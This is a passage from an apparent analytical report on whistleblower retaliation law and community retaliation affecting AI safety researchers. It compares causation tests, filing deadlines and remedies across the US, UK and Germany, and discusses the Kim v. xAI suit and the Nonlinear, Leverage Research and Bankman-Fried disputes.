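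In San Francisco, a confidential report to the attorney general would have the best protection if the researcher suspects the client of breaking SB 53's ban on misleading statements. Section 1833(b) would then prevent the client from winning a trade-secret claim against the researcher, and the evaluator could not lawfully have a rule against the report. In New York, if the researcher wants to report a danger that breaks no law, section 740 might protect the researcher's job. The client could still sue the researcher over its secrets, because the federal immunity in section 1833(b) would not apply without a suspected violation.

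In London, the researcher could report to the client itself, which would have no grounds to complain about receiving its own information. The Employment Rights Act would void any clause in the researcher's contract that forbade a protected disclosure to a regulator, but would not affect the evaluator's agreement with the client. The client might still sue for breach of confidence, and the researcher could argue that the disclosure was in the public interest. In Berlin, the directive would protect the researcher from liability for a disclosure necessary to reveal a breach of the AI Act.

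In all four cities, the client could respond by ending the contract. The evaluator would lose the client's fee, which is part of the $2.4 million that does not come from the foundation, and the colleagues who test the client's model would have nothing to work on. The law might protect the researcher from dismissal, but it would not protect those colleagues if the evaluator could no longer afford to pay them.

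## How a retaliation claim is proved and decided

Suppose the researcher at the invented evaluator tells a board member about the misspent grant and the softened test result. Six weeks later the director dismisses the researcher, citing the budget. The researcher earned $180,000 a year and needs 14 months to find another job. To win a retaliation claim, the researcher must establish a protected disclosure, the employer's knowledge of it, a harmful act, and a causal link between the report and the harm. The laws differ most on the causal link and who has to prove it.

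### From the report to the dismissal

Even if a law covers this kind of report, the researcher has to prove what the report contained. An email that identifies the grant, the dates and the donor's terms is much better evidence than a conversation. The researcher does not have to name a statute, but a general complaint about how the director runs projects may be too vague. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal in London held that a disclosure must contain enough specific facts to tend to show wrongdoing.

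An employer may also argue that a safety researcher who reported a problem was only doing their job. California's section 1102.5 protects reports even when reporting is part of someone's duties. In False Claims Act cases, however, several courts have expected compliance staff to do more than report problems in the usual way, because otherwise the employer might not realise that they were alleging fraud. A researcher whose job is to write up test results would therefore do well to state plainly that a particular change looks unlawful.

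The employer must also have known who made the report, so anonymous whistleblowers have to show that the employer worked out who they were. At the evaluator, where so few people saw the raw results, a judge might readily infer that the director guessed. An attempt to unmask the author would be stronger evidence. Venable's *A Cautionary Tale for Nonprofits on Respecting Whistleblower Protections* describes how Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, twice asked the bank's security team to find out who had written anonymous letters about an executive he had recruited. The bank concluded that he had honestly but mistakenly thought this was lawful. Britain's financial regulator still fined him £642,000, and the whistleblower did not have to sue. The Charity Commission has no power to fine a charity's director for doing the same.

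Sometimes the person who makes the decision knows nothing about the report. For example, the director might tell the board that the researcher's work has declined, and the board might dismiss the researcher in good faith. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that when a manager hides the real reason behind an invented one, and the decision-maker accepts the invented reason, the hidden reason counts as the reason for the dismissal. American courts reach similar results in many cases.

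Dismissal is plainly harmful, but retaliation can be subtler. For discrimination complaints, the US Supreme Court asks whether the employer's action might have discouraged a reasonable worker from complaining, and courts often apply similar tests under whistleblower laws. Taking the researcher off the client's project would probably qualify, since it removes the work that makes the job valuable. In Britain, failing to renew a fixed-term contract counts as a dismissal, which helps people whose posts depend on a grant. Someone who resigns in protest has a harder case, because they usually have to show that the employer made it intolerable to stay.

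Employers rarely admit a causal link, so employees rely on circumstantial evidence. The six-week gap would help the researcher. American courts have often found a gap of three or four months too long to prove causation by itself. It would also help if the director gave one reason in the dismissal letter and another later, or hired a replacement soon after claiming a lack of money. Comparing the researcher with colleagues would be less useful in a group of 30, where perhaps nobody else has a similar job.

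Some employers openly link a dismissal to what the person wrote. SpaceX dismissed four engineers in June 2022, the day after they circulated an open letter about Elon Musk's sexual remarks on social media. It cited their part in writing the letter. Four more lost their jobs within weeks, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks Win Right*. The legal dispute is mostly about whether the law protected the letter. SpaceX denies the engineers' allegations, according to UNN's *Harassment, sexist remarks and unlawful dismissal*.

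### How large a part the report must have played

An American employee who alleges retaliation for complaining of discrimination ordinarily has to show that the employer would not have acted "but for" the complaint, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013). Courts usually approach such cases in stages. The employee presents a basic case, the employer offers a lawful reason for its action, and the employee then has to prove that this reason is a pretext.

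Many whistleblower laws use the contributing-factor test, which requires the employee to show only that the report played some part in the decision. The employer can then escape liability only by proving, with "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. This means showing that its version is highly probable, not just more likely than not.

The choice of test could decide the researcher's case. Suppose the evaluator had to cut one post, the director chose the researcher partly because of the report, and the evidence is evenly balanced on whether the director would have chosen the same person without it. The researcher loses under the but-for test, which requires the researcher to prove that the director would not have, but wins under the contributing-factor test, which requires the evaluator to prove that the director would have.

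Trevor Murray's case against the bank UBS resembles the dispute over the softened test result. Murray, a research strategist, said that managers had pressed him to slant his reports on mortgage securities and that UBS dismissed him in 2012 because he complained. He sued under section 1514A of Sarbanes-Oxley, and in 2017 a jury awarded him about $900,000. An appeal court overturned the verdict because the jury had not found that UBS meant to retaliate, but the Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that he did not have to prove such intent. In 2025 the appeal court ordered a new trial on another ground, which left Murray without a final judgment 13 years after his dismissal. The trial judge had told jurors that Murray's complaint need only have "tended to affect" the decision to dismiss him, and the appeal court held that it must actually have affected that decision.

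Sections 4712 and 7623(d) use the contributing-factor test. Under section 4712, which covers federal grantees, the researcher can meet it by showing that the director knew about the report and acted soon enough for a reasonable person to see a connection. The False Claims Act has no such provision, and several federal appeals courts require but-for causation. New York's section 740 forbids retaliation "because" of a report and gives the employer a defence if it acted on other grounds, so a New York court may well be stricter than a California court.

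California's test appears in section 1102.6 of its Labor Code. Some courts kept using the older stages until the state's Supreme Court ruled against this in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Since 2024, the state has also presumed retaliation under section 98.6 when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of protected activity, including reports that section 1102.5 protects. The employer can rebut the presumption, but the researcher, dismissed after about 42 days, would start with an advantage. The presumption would not help someone whose director waited to dismiss them until the grant ran out four months later.

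The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a U.S. Senate bill, applies the contributing-factor test to complaints at the Labor Department. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, it does not mention a burden of proof for cases that move to federal court. A judge would probably apply the contributing-factor test there too, though an employer could argue for the but-for rule.

British law makes dismissal harder to prove than lesser forms of retaliation. A worker who loses a bonus or a project wins if the report had more than a trivial influence on the decision, and the employer has to show why it acted. A dismissed employee wins only if the report was the main reason. The employer must prove its reason if the employee has worked there long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal, which currently takes two years and will take six months from January 2027. Until then, a researcher dismissed in their first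 year at a London evaluator has to prove the employer's motive.

Under the EU directive, once someone proves that they reported and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation for the report, and the employer must show that it had properly justified grounds. So in Berlin, the director would have to produce the budget figures and explain the choice of person. The presumption applies only if the report qualifies under the directive.

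### Where to file, and how soon

Complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley and the tax whistleblower law go to the Labor Department, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) investigates. The law gives OSHA 60 days, but investigations often last much longer. If OSHA finds for the employee, it can order the employer to reinstate them immediately, even if the employer appeals to an administrative judge. An employee who has no final decision after 180 days can start again in federal court before a jury. The Senate bill copies this procedure. It allows up to six years for a lawsuit, but only people who first complained to the Labor Department can sue, and they have 90 days to make that complaint.

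Employees of federal grantees have three years to complain to the inspector general. If the agency denies relief, or has not acted within 210 days, they can sue. Under the False Claims Act and the state laws, employees can go straight to court. In California, they can also file a free complaint with the Labor Commissioner.

Each law is assumed to cover the researcher's report, and the table gives foreign awards in dollars. It uses Germany as the EU example because the directive leaves procedure to national law.

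| Law | First step and deadline | Part the report must have played | Researcher's back pay | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Inspector general, 3 years | Contributing factor | $210,000 | Job back, other losses, legal costs |
| False Claims Act | Federal court, 3 years | Decisive, in several appeals courts | $420,000 | Job back, other losses, legal costs |
| 26 U.S.C. 7623(d) | Labor Department, 180 days | Contributing factor | $420,000 | Job back, lost benefits, other losses, legal costs |
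| 18 U.S.C. 1514A | Labor Department, 180 days | Contributing factor | $210,000 | Job back, other losses, legal costs |
| S. 1792 (proposed) | Labor Department, 90 days | Contributing factor, at least at the Labor Department | $420,000 | Job back, other losses, legal costs |
| California 1102.5 | State court, 3 years; or Labor Commissioner, 1 year | Contributing factor | $210,000 | Job back, distress, penalty up to $10,000, legal costs |
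| New York 740 | State court, 2 years | Probably decisive | $210,000 | Job back or future pay, penalty up to $10,000, punitive damages, legal costs |
| New Jersey | State court, 1 year | Probably decisive | $210,000 | Job back, punitive damages, legal costs |
| UK | Employment tribunal, 3 months, rising to 6 when a 2025 reform takes effect | Main reason, for a dismissal | $210,000 | Future losses without a cap |
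| Germany | Labour court, 3 weeks | Presumed | $210,000 | Job continues if the dismissal is void |

SB 53 also uses the contributing-factor test and provides for injunctions and legal costs, but it does not cover an evaluator's staff. New York's section 715-b lists no remedies, so it is uncertain what an employee could recover under it.

A researcher who waited 14 months to consider a claim would have missed the deadlines in London, Berlin and New Jersey and at the Labor Department, but could still bring claims under section 4712, the False Claims Act, section 1102.5 and section 740. In the United States, the time limit normally runs from the day the employer announces the dismissal, so notice periods and internal appeals do not extend it.

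Many American employers require new staff to agree that a private arbitrator, not a court, will decide any dispute. Sarbanes-Oxley and the tax law override such agreements. Claims under section 1102.5 often have to go to arbitration, and in 2020 a federal appeals court sent a section 4712 claim there as well. The eight SpaceX engineers avoided arbitration only because a 2022 law exempts disputes about sexual harassment. A researcher who complained about a test result could not use that law. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the engineers on 10 November 2026, by two votes to one, but no court has tested their allegations, more than four years after their dismissal and more than two after they sued.

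The UK addresses delay through interim relief, which an employee must request within seven days of dismissal. The tribunal holds a short hearing to decide whether the whistleblowing claim is likely to succeed, which judges have interpreted as well above a 50% chance. If the employee meets this test and the employer refuses to take them back, the tribunal orders the employer to keep paying their salary until the final hearing. The employee keeps this money even if the claim fails. The researcher would receive $15,000 each month. But a week is very little time to find a lawyer and gather evidence that is mostly in the employer's files. California courts can order reinstatement while a section 1102.5 case continues if there is reasonable cause to believe the employer broke the law, which is an easier test to meet.

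### What the researcher could recover

Fourteen months of lost pay at $15,000 a month comes to $210,000. The False Claims Act and the tax whistleblower law double this to $420,000, and the Senate bill would do the same. Anything the researcher earned elsewhere during those months reduces the award. If the new job pays only $150,000 a year, a court might add compensation for the difference, perhaps $60,000 for two years.

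The doubled sum is now available only for certain reports about money, such as false claims for federal funds. If the researcher lost the job for reporting the softened test result, back pay is usually $210,000, even though the danger to the public may be far greater. The Senate bill would remove this difference.

Reinstatement is less attractive when the employer has 30 staff and the director who dismissed the researcher still runs it. Courts can award future pay instead, but nonprofit pay includes no shares that might have grown in value. This limits what a lawyer can earn from the case.

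If taking the claim through trial requires $150,000 of legal work, a lawyer working for 40% of the award would receive $84,000 from the ordinary sum, $168,000 from the doubled one, and nothing if the claim failed. The smaller case would be worth taking only if the court ordered the employer to pay legal costs. If the researcher pays the lawyer directly and recovers all the costs after winning, the claim needs a 42% chance of success to break even, or 26% with doubled back pay. In British tribunals, and in German labour courts at first instance, each side normally pays its own lawyer, so the researcher would need a 71% chance at the same cost, although a simpler hearing might cost much less.

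Delay reduces the value further. An award of $210,000 received three years late without interest is worth about $181,000 at a discount rate of 5% a year. Most of the statutes provide for interest, but the researcher still has to pay rent while waiting. Settling for half the back pay, $105,000, can therefore make sense even with a good case, since a trial with a 60% chance of winning is worth only $66,000 on average after legal costs. Settlements usually include a promise of silence, so the people who might learn most from the dispute, such as the evaluator's funders, may never hear of it.

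### How often claims succeed

Few claims end in a formal win. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied more than 700 decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley and found in 2007 that 3.6% of employees had won at the OSHA stage and 6.5% at the hearing that followed. The Government Accountability Office covered all the whistleblower laws that OSHA enforced and counted settlements as well. It reported in 2009 that about a fifth of the complaints OSHA completed in fiscal year 2007 had ended in the whistleblower's favour, mostly through settlements.

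These figures are old and come mainly from companies. Later decisions, including Murray's, have made Sarbanes-Oxley claims easier for employees in some respects. But Moberly found that many early claimants lost on legal grounds, such as working for an employer that the Act did not cover, before anyone examined the employer's motive. Staff at evaluators could easily lose on coverage too.

In Britain, the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Whistleblowing reported in 2020 that only about 12% of whistleblowers won in the tribunal judgments researchers examined. That figure excludes settled cases, which probably include many of the strongest, and some claimants had no lawyer. Even so, it suggests that a London researcher should not expect the 71% chance of winning that would justify spending $150,000.

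Neither set of figures covers people who never bring a claim. In 1995 the Research Triangle Institute surveyed people who had reported scientific misconduct in research funded by the US health department. Of the 68 who replied, 69% said they had suffered at least one harmful consequence. Pressure to drop the allegation, counter-accusations and shunning by colleagues were more common than dismissal. The respondents were researchers in institutions that depended on grants, so their situation was closer to an AI evaluator's than that of the claimants in the tribunal figures. But the survey was small, relied on people's own accounts and dealt mostly with biomedical science.

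Workplace surveys rarely report on nonprofits separately. The Ethics Resource Center's National Nonprofit Ethics Survey of 2007 questioned several hundred nonprofit employees in the US. Just over half had seen misconduct in the previous year, and nearly 40% of those had not reported it, often because they expected no action or feared retaliation. The centre's successor, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, found that 79% of American workers who reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation in 2020, up from 44% in 2017. That figure covers workers in general, and it cannot be compared with a tribunal's findings because respondents decided for themselves what counted as retaliation. No comparable survey covers AI nonprofits.

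### The suit against xAI

A suit by Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, may show how a court treats internal warnings about AI safety under California's general whistleblower law. His lawyers set out his account in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026. SpaceX is also a defendant because it now owns xAI. When Kim joined in April 2024, xAI had around 30 employees, about as many as the invented evaluator.

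Kim alleges that from December 2024 he complained to his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, and to others that the company was neglecting safety. He says he warned that the Grok chatbot could help people make bombs or biological weapons. In summer 2025 he studied Grok's racial and political bias with Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser. He sent a written report to the legal department in August, and Ba received a copy. On 12 September Kim briefed Musk. Three days later, in the week he planned to present the work to xAI's leaders, Ba told him that the project was "not working out" and dismissed him.

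If this account is accurate, Kim can easily show that Ba knew about the reports, and the dismissal fell well within California's 90-day window. Kim also says Hendrycks objected during the dismissal meeting and later told him that Ba had kept changing his reasons. Hendrycks would be an important witness, but xAI's lawyers could question his impartiality because he founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president the week before the suit. They could also point out that Kim had complained for nine months without losing his job, and had been promoted at the start of that period.

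Kim also alleges that xAI wanted to stop his shares from vesting. This could have weakened his claim under a but-for test, because an employer that wanted to save money might have dismissed him regardless of what he reported. Under the contributing-factor test, his claim could succeed even if xAI had both motives.

Kim may find it harder to show that he reported a breach of law, although he only has to show that he had reasonable cause to believe there was one. He relies partly on a federal ban on spreading weapons instructions, but the clause he cites requires knowledge that the recipient plans a violent crime, and xAI can answer that it does not know its users' plans. He also cites a California provision that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the use of AI, which reads more like a principle than a rule that a company can break. His argument that xAI misled consumers by presenting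 Grok as safe and unbiased looks stronger, since false advertising is clearly unlawful. He cannot use SB 53 because it took effect more than three months after he lost his job, though the OpenAI researchers dismissed in autumn 2026 might be able to.

The suit has five claims: retaliation under sections 1102.5 and 98.6, wrongful dismissal, unfair competition, and breach of the duty of good faith in his employment contract. Kim seeks lost pay and benefits, damages for distress, punitive damages and legal costs, and has asked for a jury. He does not ask the court for his job back, though he says he wrote to Musk on the night of his dismissal to request it and got no reply.

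xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the suit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports that Ba left xAI in February 2026 to return to the University of Toronto. Press accounts of the case include no reply from him. On 16 October Kim repeated his allegations to the New York City Council. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who manages government relations for SpaceX, testified that she did not know about his dismissal. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters that she did not believe this. Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos* describes Castillo Madrid as avoiding the subject.

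The press had reported no ruling in Kim's case by mid-October. xAI may first ask the judge to dismiss some of the claims, and the judge would then have to decide whether the laws Kim cites cover a report about a dangerous model. That ruling would not bind other courts, but a published appeal decision would bind California's trial courts, including in cases involving nonprofit evaluators.

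## Retaliation in close-knit research communities

Back pay replaces a lost salary, but an AI safety researcher can lose much more. Suppose the researcher at the invented evaluator shares a rented house with two colleagues, and they side with the director and ask the researcher to move out. A grant adviser hears the director's version over dinner and turns down the researcher's application for independent funding. The organisers of a small conference do not invite the researcher because they want to avoid a scene. None of these people employs the researcher, and each may honestly believe the researcher is difficult or dishonest.

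Many AI safety groups grew out of two overlapping communities where retaliation could easily happen. Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, an online forum about clearer thinking whose members have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. In both, people are often each other's colleagues, funders, housemates and friends.

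### What the law leaves out

American whistleblower statutes mostly bind employers, so they do not cover retaliation by a housemate, a conference organiser or a foundation that never employed the whistleblower. They also do not usually cover a concern that someone first confided to a friend or a respected older member, as people in a close community often do.

The EU Whistleblower Directive's examples of retaliation include damage to someone's reputation, particularly on social media, and blacklisting across a sector through an informal agreement. But a claimant has to connect the harm to the report and to someone responsible for it. A whistleblower whose friends stop calling has no decision to challenge, and a grant adviser who rejects the whistleblower's application a year later can point to many other rejected applicants.

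Defamation law may help if the director spreads a false story, but not if the director only says that the researcher was hard to work with, which courts usually treat as opinion. Even a strong case would be expensive and would require the researcher to repeat the whole dispute in public.

### Nonlinear

Nonlinear is a small AI safety nonprofit that Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded in 2021. Spartz, who had made his money from internet businesses, paid most of its costs. In 2022 Nonlinear also received $599,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $15,000 from Open Philanthropy, both major funders of AI safety work. Woods and Spartz, who are a couple, lived with Spartz's brother Drew and some of their staff, and moved between rented homes once or twice a month.

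In March 2023 Woods and Drew Spartz visited an office for people in these communities, which Ben Pace had helped to run. Another visitor told Pace that two former Nonlinear employees had had terrible experiences there and were afraid to say so. Pace interviewed 10 to 15 people and published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (Pace, 2023) that September, calling the former employees "Alice" and "Chloe".

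Alice and another woman worked for Nonlinear in 2022 for $1,000 a month plus living expenses. According to Pace, they were isolated and depended on the founders for money, housing and company. He also reported that Woods had asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border, and that both women feared Spartz would try to destroy their careers if they spoke. People told Pace that Spartz had talked of "crushing" his enemies and of hiring someone to stalk an opponent. Spartz denies having said this about himself and thinks he was describing what other people might do. Pace estimated an 85% probability that the two women had credible reason to fear retaliation far beyond what staff faced at any other organisation in these communities. He was unsure how to compare Nonlinear with large AI companies that used non-disparagement agreements.

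In December, Nonlinear published a rebuttal with an appendix of about 200 pages. Nonlinear called the accusations almost entirely false, misleading or exaggerated, and noted that they came from two of its 21 staff. It valued the pay package at about $70,000 a year, mostly in travel, food and housing, and said that Chloe had a written contract. It also said that the drugs were legal medicine from a pharmacy. According to Nonlinear, Alice lived apart from the founders for two of the four months she worked there, and had told them that her own business brought in about $3,000 a month.

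Both sides agree on many facts, including the $1,000 stipend, the shared homes, and Chloe's driving in Puerto Rico for a month or two without a licence. Nonlinear says she enjoyed driving and risked only a small fine. It now employs people only remotely and has dropped the pay arrangement. The two sides still strongly disagree about motive, whether staff could refuse requests, and details such as whether anyone fetched vegan food for Alice when she was ill.

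The evidence on retaliation consists mainly of two exchanges after Alice left. Pace paraphrases the founders as saying they had offered her rooms with their friends if she promised not to tell those friends lies about them. Pace saw this as making basic help to someone in need conditional on her silence. Some months later, Woods sent Alice messages that Pace read as a veiled threat to her career. Nonlinear paraphrases the messages as a request to stop attacking Woods, with a warning that if Woods had to tell the truth about what Alice had done, "it will end your career".

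The two sides largely agree that Woods gave a warning and disagree about whether Alice deserved it. Nonlinear argues that Alice had spent months spreading falsehoods, that anyone may correct the record, and that people call this retaliation only when the person doing it has higher status. Someone facing a false accusation must be able to answer it, but such a warning would frighten an honest person as much as a dishonest one. The usual legal test is whether the reporter reasonably believed what they said. No tribunal has applied it here, and it would be hard to bring the case before one because Alice's employment status was unclear, the group kept moving between countries, and she had told other members of the community, not a regulator.

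Nonlinear also threatened to sue Pace and his employer, Lightcone, for libel. Pace had sent the founders his list of concerns less than a week before publication and spoken to them for three hours. They asked for another week to gather evidence, and when he refused, they wrote that they would sue if he published the post as it stood. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, took this as intimidation. The founders say it was a last resort after Pace declined to look at documents that would have disproved some of his claims. Shortly before publication, Spencer Greenberg, a well-known member of the community who had read a draft, sent message records relevant to the vegan food story, but the post appeared without them. Nonlinear eventually decided not to sue because it thought a lawsuit "would increase p(doom)", the community's shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

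Pace promised Alice and Chloe $5,000 each from his own money, to be paid after publication, for their courage and the dozens of hours they had spent helping him. He disclosed this in the post. Nonlinear argues that the promise made him reluctant to change his mind. Official award programmes pay only after an agency has collected money, whereas Pace's payment depended only on publication. Paying the sources for their time, whatever he decided to publish, would have been easier to defend.

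Nobody independent investigated Pace's accusations against Nonlinear. Pace told readers that he had searched mainly for negative information, and his employer, Lightcone, runs LessWrong, one of the forums where he published. The evidence in Nonlinear's rebuttal came from the people he had accused. Few readers will have read the whole rebuttal and its appendices, as Ozy Brennan did to write a third-party summary. Brennan complained of having spent too long on "whether a complete stranger got a vegan burger".

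Chloe wrote after publication that discussing her time at Nonlinear had been painful and frightening, but that it now felt as if it was in the past. Three months later Nonlinear published claims about both women's mental health and about Alice's disputes with earlier employers. It said readers needed this to understand why the two had felt mistreated. It left out their names, but people who knew them could recognise them. Anyone thinking of reporting a future employer may expect similar exposure. The founders suffered too. They describe losing invitations to events over rumours they could not answer, and Woods wrote that she had been unable to sleep or eat.

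### Leverage Research

Leverage Research was a nonprofit whose members studied psychology, looked for better ways to improve the world, and organised early effective altruism conferences. At first, they lived and worked together in shared houses, in Brooklyn and then in Oakland. The original project broke up in 2019, although an organisation of the same name continued with other work.

In 2021 an anonymous writer published *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* on LessWrong. The writer explained that people who had known the group socially were familiar with the facts, but that nobody had collected them in one public place, and that Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders, was now looking for funding in a new field. That October Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an account under her own name. She alleged that intensive psychological sessions, led by people who had power over members'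 work and social lives, had caused her lasting distress, and that she had been afraid to speak about it after she left.

Anders said publicly that he was sorry for what she had been through, and Leverage began an inquiry. In December the group's former head of operations, who writes as Cathleen, published a long essay defending the attempt. Larissa, a Leverage staff member, has described the early organisation as "essentially a small community" experimenting with ways of doing research. If so, it may never have had normal workplace safeguards.

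Leverage and its critics agree that members tried experimental psychological techniques on one another and that some of them were hurt. They disagree about how many were hurt, how far the leaders were responsible, and secrecy. Leverage had restricted what members could share, explaining that outsiders might misuse its research and harm themselves. This is a reasonable concern about a psychological technique, but the same rules can make members unsure whether they may describe what happened to them.

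Legal caution also kept people quiet. One LessWrong user wrote that he had never written publicly about his bad experiences with the group, partly because both Leverage and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement, had used confidentiality agreements and legal threats with people around him. Another user replied that this did not show a cover-up, because organisations that settle a dispute with each other often agree to keep it confidential.

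Leverage published the results of its inquiry in 2022. It acknowledged that a small number of former members had had very negative experiences, and reported that others valued their time there. Many organisations would have admitted less. But Leverage ran the inquiry itself, and the people most afraid of an organisation are the least likely to talk to its investigators, so more former members may have had very negative experiences than it reported.

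Curzi no longer depended on Leverage for work or housing when she wrote, so the group had few ways left to punish her. Someone still living in one of its houses would have taken a much greater risk.

### The warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017 with other effective altruists, including Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Mac Aulay and a group of colleagues left the firm in April 2018. She later wrote that their reasons included concerns about risk management and business ethics.

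In March 2023 TIME reported that people from Alameda had repeatedly warned leaders of effective altruism about Bankman-Fried from 2018 onwards, describing him as dishonest and negligent. The leaders included William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, and Nick Beckstead. Both were trustees of CEA's parent charity, now called Effective Ventures. Bankman-Fried sat on CEA's board until 2019.

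Bankman-Fried later founded the FTX exchange and became one of the largest funders of AI safety work. The FTX Future Fund, launched in 2022, committed more than $100 million in its first months, with Beckstead as its chief executive and MacAskill as an adviser. The fund also paid for part of the project that Alice and Nonlinear later fought over. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

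Nobody disputes that the group left Alameda or that some leaders heard complaints, but accounts differ on how serious the complaints sounded at the time. None of the early employees told TIME that they had foreseen fraud on such a scale, and some leaders apparently saw the matter as an ordinary start-up quarrel. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer, told the magazine that MacAskill had sided with Bankman-Fried. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions while an investigation was under way. MacAskill has said that he knew nothing of the fraud and felt betrayed.

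Effective Ventures hired a law firm, Mintz, to investigate, and MacAskill and Beckstead recused themselves from the boards' decisions about FTX. In 2024 the charity announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone there had known about the fraud. It withheld the report to protect people who had spoken in confidence and to preserve legal privilege. The Charity Commission held an inquiry into the British charity and concluded that the trustees had taken appropriate steps to protect its money after FTX collapsed.

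These findings are important, but the leaders could have known nothing of the fraud and still have been careless with reports that Bankman-Fried was dishonest. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the American board over disagreements about the crisis, wrote in 2024 that she doubted the community was learning the right lessons from it.

No review has found that anyone retaliated against the people who left Alameda, who had already given up their jobs there. But Bankman-Fried, whom they had warned about, was soon funding much of the field, and by 2022 anyone who hoped for a grant had good reason not to repeat the warnings. This discouraged criticism even if he never threatened anybody. The original warnings probably had no legal protection, because the people who gave them were warning a charity's leaders about a private trading firm.

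### Who handles complaints

The main complaints body in effective altruism is CEA's community health team. It hears reports about people and organisations, advises event organisers and others on how to respond, and sometimes helps the parties directly. In one 12-month period around 2021, it handled 19 cases of harm between individuals. Julia Wise, a member of the team, told TIME that about 20 complaints a year was typical.

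Alice and Chloe complained to CEA about Nonlinear in 2022. They asked it not to pass their complaints on to the founders, and they were not yet willing to publish an account themselves. CEA stopped inviting Nonlinear to present at its conferences. This kept the complaints confidential, but the founders faced a penalty without knowing the case against them.

After Pace criticised the team, Chana, one of its managers, replied that the team does not see pursuing justice as its mission and cannot always protect people from bullies. It may decline to act because it disagrees with the complainant, because of the time or legal risk involved, or because the complainant will not let it ask for the other side's account. The team rarely publishes its findings. Chana denied that it rarely uses what it learns, and said that advising on other people's decisions is part of its daily work.

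This description is honest about the service's limits. The team has no power to demand documents. CEA belonged to the charity whose trustees had heard the warnings about Bankman-Fried, so a complainant might reasonably doubt its independence in a case involving those trustees. Its record is also hard to judge because successful cases usually stay private, as one forum user pointed out, while failures may become public scandals.

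Volunteers also mediate, and some communities set up temporary panels. In 2022 the person in charge of rationalist meetups banned a local organiser from an event after others accused him of misconduct. He objected, and she agreed to accept the result of a community investigation. The panel's principles included promptly telling accused people about the allegations and letting them present evidence and propose witnesses. Its report omitted the allegations it could not substantiate, as the organiser had asked.

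A panel like this works when both sides accept its authority. Nonlinear says it asked Alice and Chloe several times to try conflict resolution and that they refused. People who fear an employer will often refuse to sit down with them, so mediation is least likely where the risk of retaliation is highest. A panel could hear the two sides separately, but it would need funding and members with no friends on either side.

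### The argument over public accusation

Anyone can publish an accusation on the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong, and readers respond within hours. Pace wrote in *Closing Notes on Nonlinear Investigation* that the aim was to share credible allegations openly so that the community could assess them together.

Rumours were already affecting Nonlinear's reputation before anything was published, and its founders could not answer stories that nobody would show them. A public post at least told them what the accusations were. It also warned job applicants, who had no other way to learn why earlier staff had left. The Bankman-Fried case also supports publication, because private warnings depended on a few leaders to act on them. If former Alameda staff had published their concerns in 2018, some charities might have been slower to rely on his money. This is uncertain, since professional investors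 with far more information trusted him too.

The main objection is that publication punishes the accused before anyone has tested the evidence. Nonlinear's full reply came three months after the accusations, when many readers had already made up their minds. Some errors would have been easy to catch. For instance, Pace wrote that Alice was the only person to go through Nonlinear's incubator programme, but Nonlinear says there were six others. Habryka maintained that most of the claims Nonlinear's defenders called false were accurate. He also argued that the strict journalistic standards critics demanded would have prevented Pace from publishing anything.

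Authors also have a legal reason to be careful, because American law generally holds people responsible for repeating a defamatory claim, even if they name the source or say they are unsure. But a rich organisation can suppress a true account by threatening to sue, because a volunteer writer may be unable to afford a defence. Those who defend Nonlinear's threat to sue think an accused person should not have to give up the right to go to court, while those who condemn it are thinking of the many wealthy people who have silenced honest critics this way.

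In the Nonlinear case, a short delay would probably have been the better choice. Pace had promised his sources a date, and a long postponement would have left them exposed to pressure. But the founders already knew who the two women were, so another week would not have revealed their identities. Asked about an anonymised version of the case, Helen Lewis, a journalist at The Atlantic, said she would be very wary of promising sources a publication date, because an investigation "isn't done until it's done". A writer can set a fixed deadline for evidence, publish the reply alongside the accusation, and leave out anything the documents contradict.

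Arbitration might have settled more of the dispute. Lightcone and Nonlinear were of similar size, and each could probably have paid for an arbitrator they both accepted. Arbitration would be much less fair if one party were a major funder, or if the accuser were a lone, unemployed researcher.

The researcher at the invented evaluator would do better to report the misspent grant or the softened test result to the board or a regulator first, because such a report has better legal protection than a forum post. There is a stronger case for posting publicly about the eviction, the lost invitation and the gossip, because no regulator handles them. Even then, the researcher would be wise to keep copies of the messages, show the post to someone outside the group before publishing it, and accuse people only of things the messages show.

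## How boards, funders and outside investigators affect retaliation

A forum post may embarrass a director, and a court may award back pay years later, but neither stops the director from dismissing a researcher who reports a concern. An organisation can make dismissal harder by arranging in advance for someone other than the accused to handle the complaint, the inquiry and decisions about the researcher's job. Nobody seems to have measured how well such arrangements prevent retaliation in AI nonprofits. The closest studies cover diverted money in charities and lawsuits against listed companies.

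### Directors independent of the chief executive

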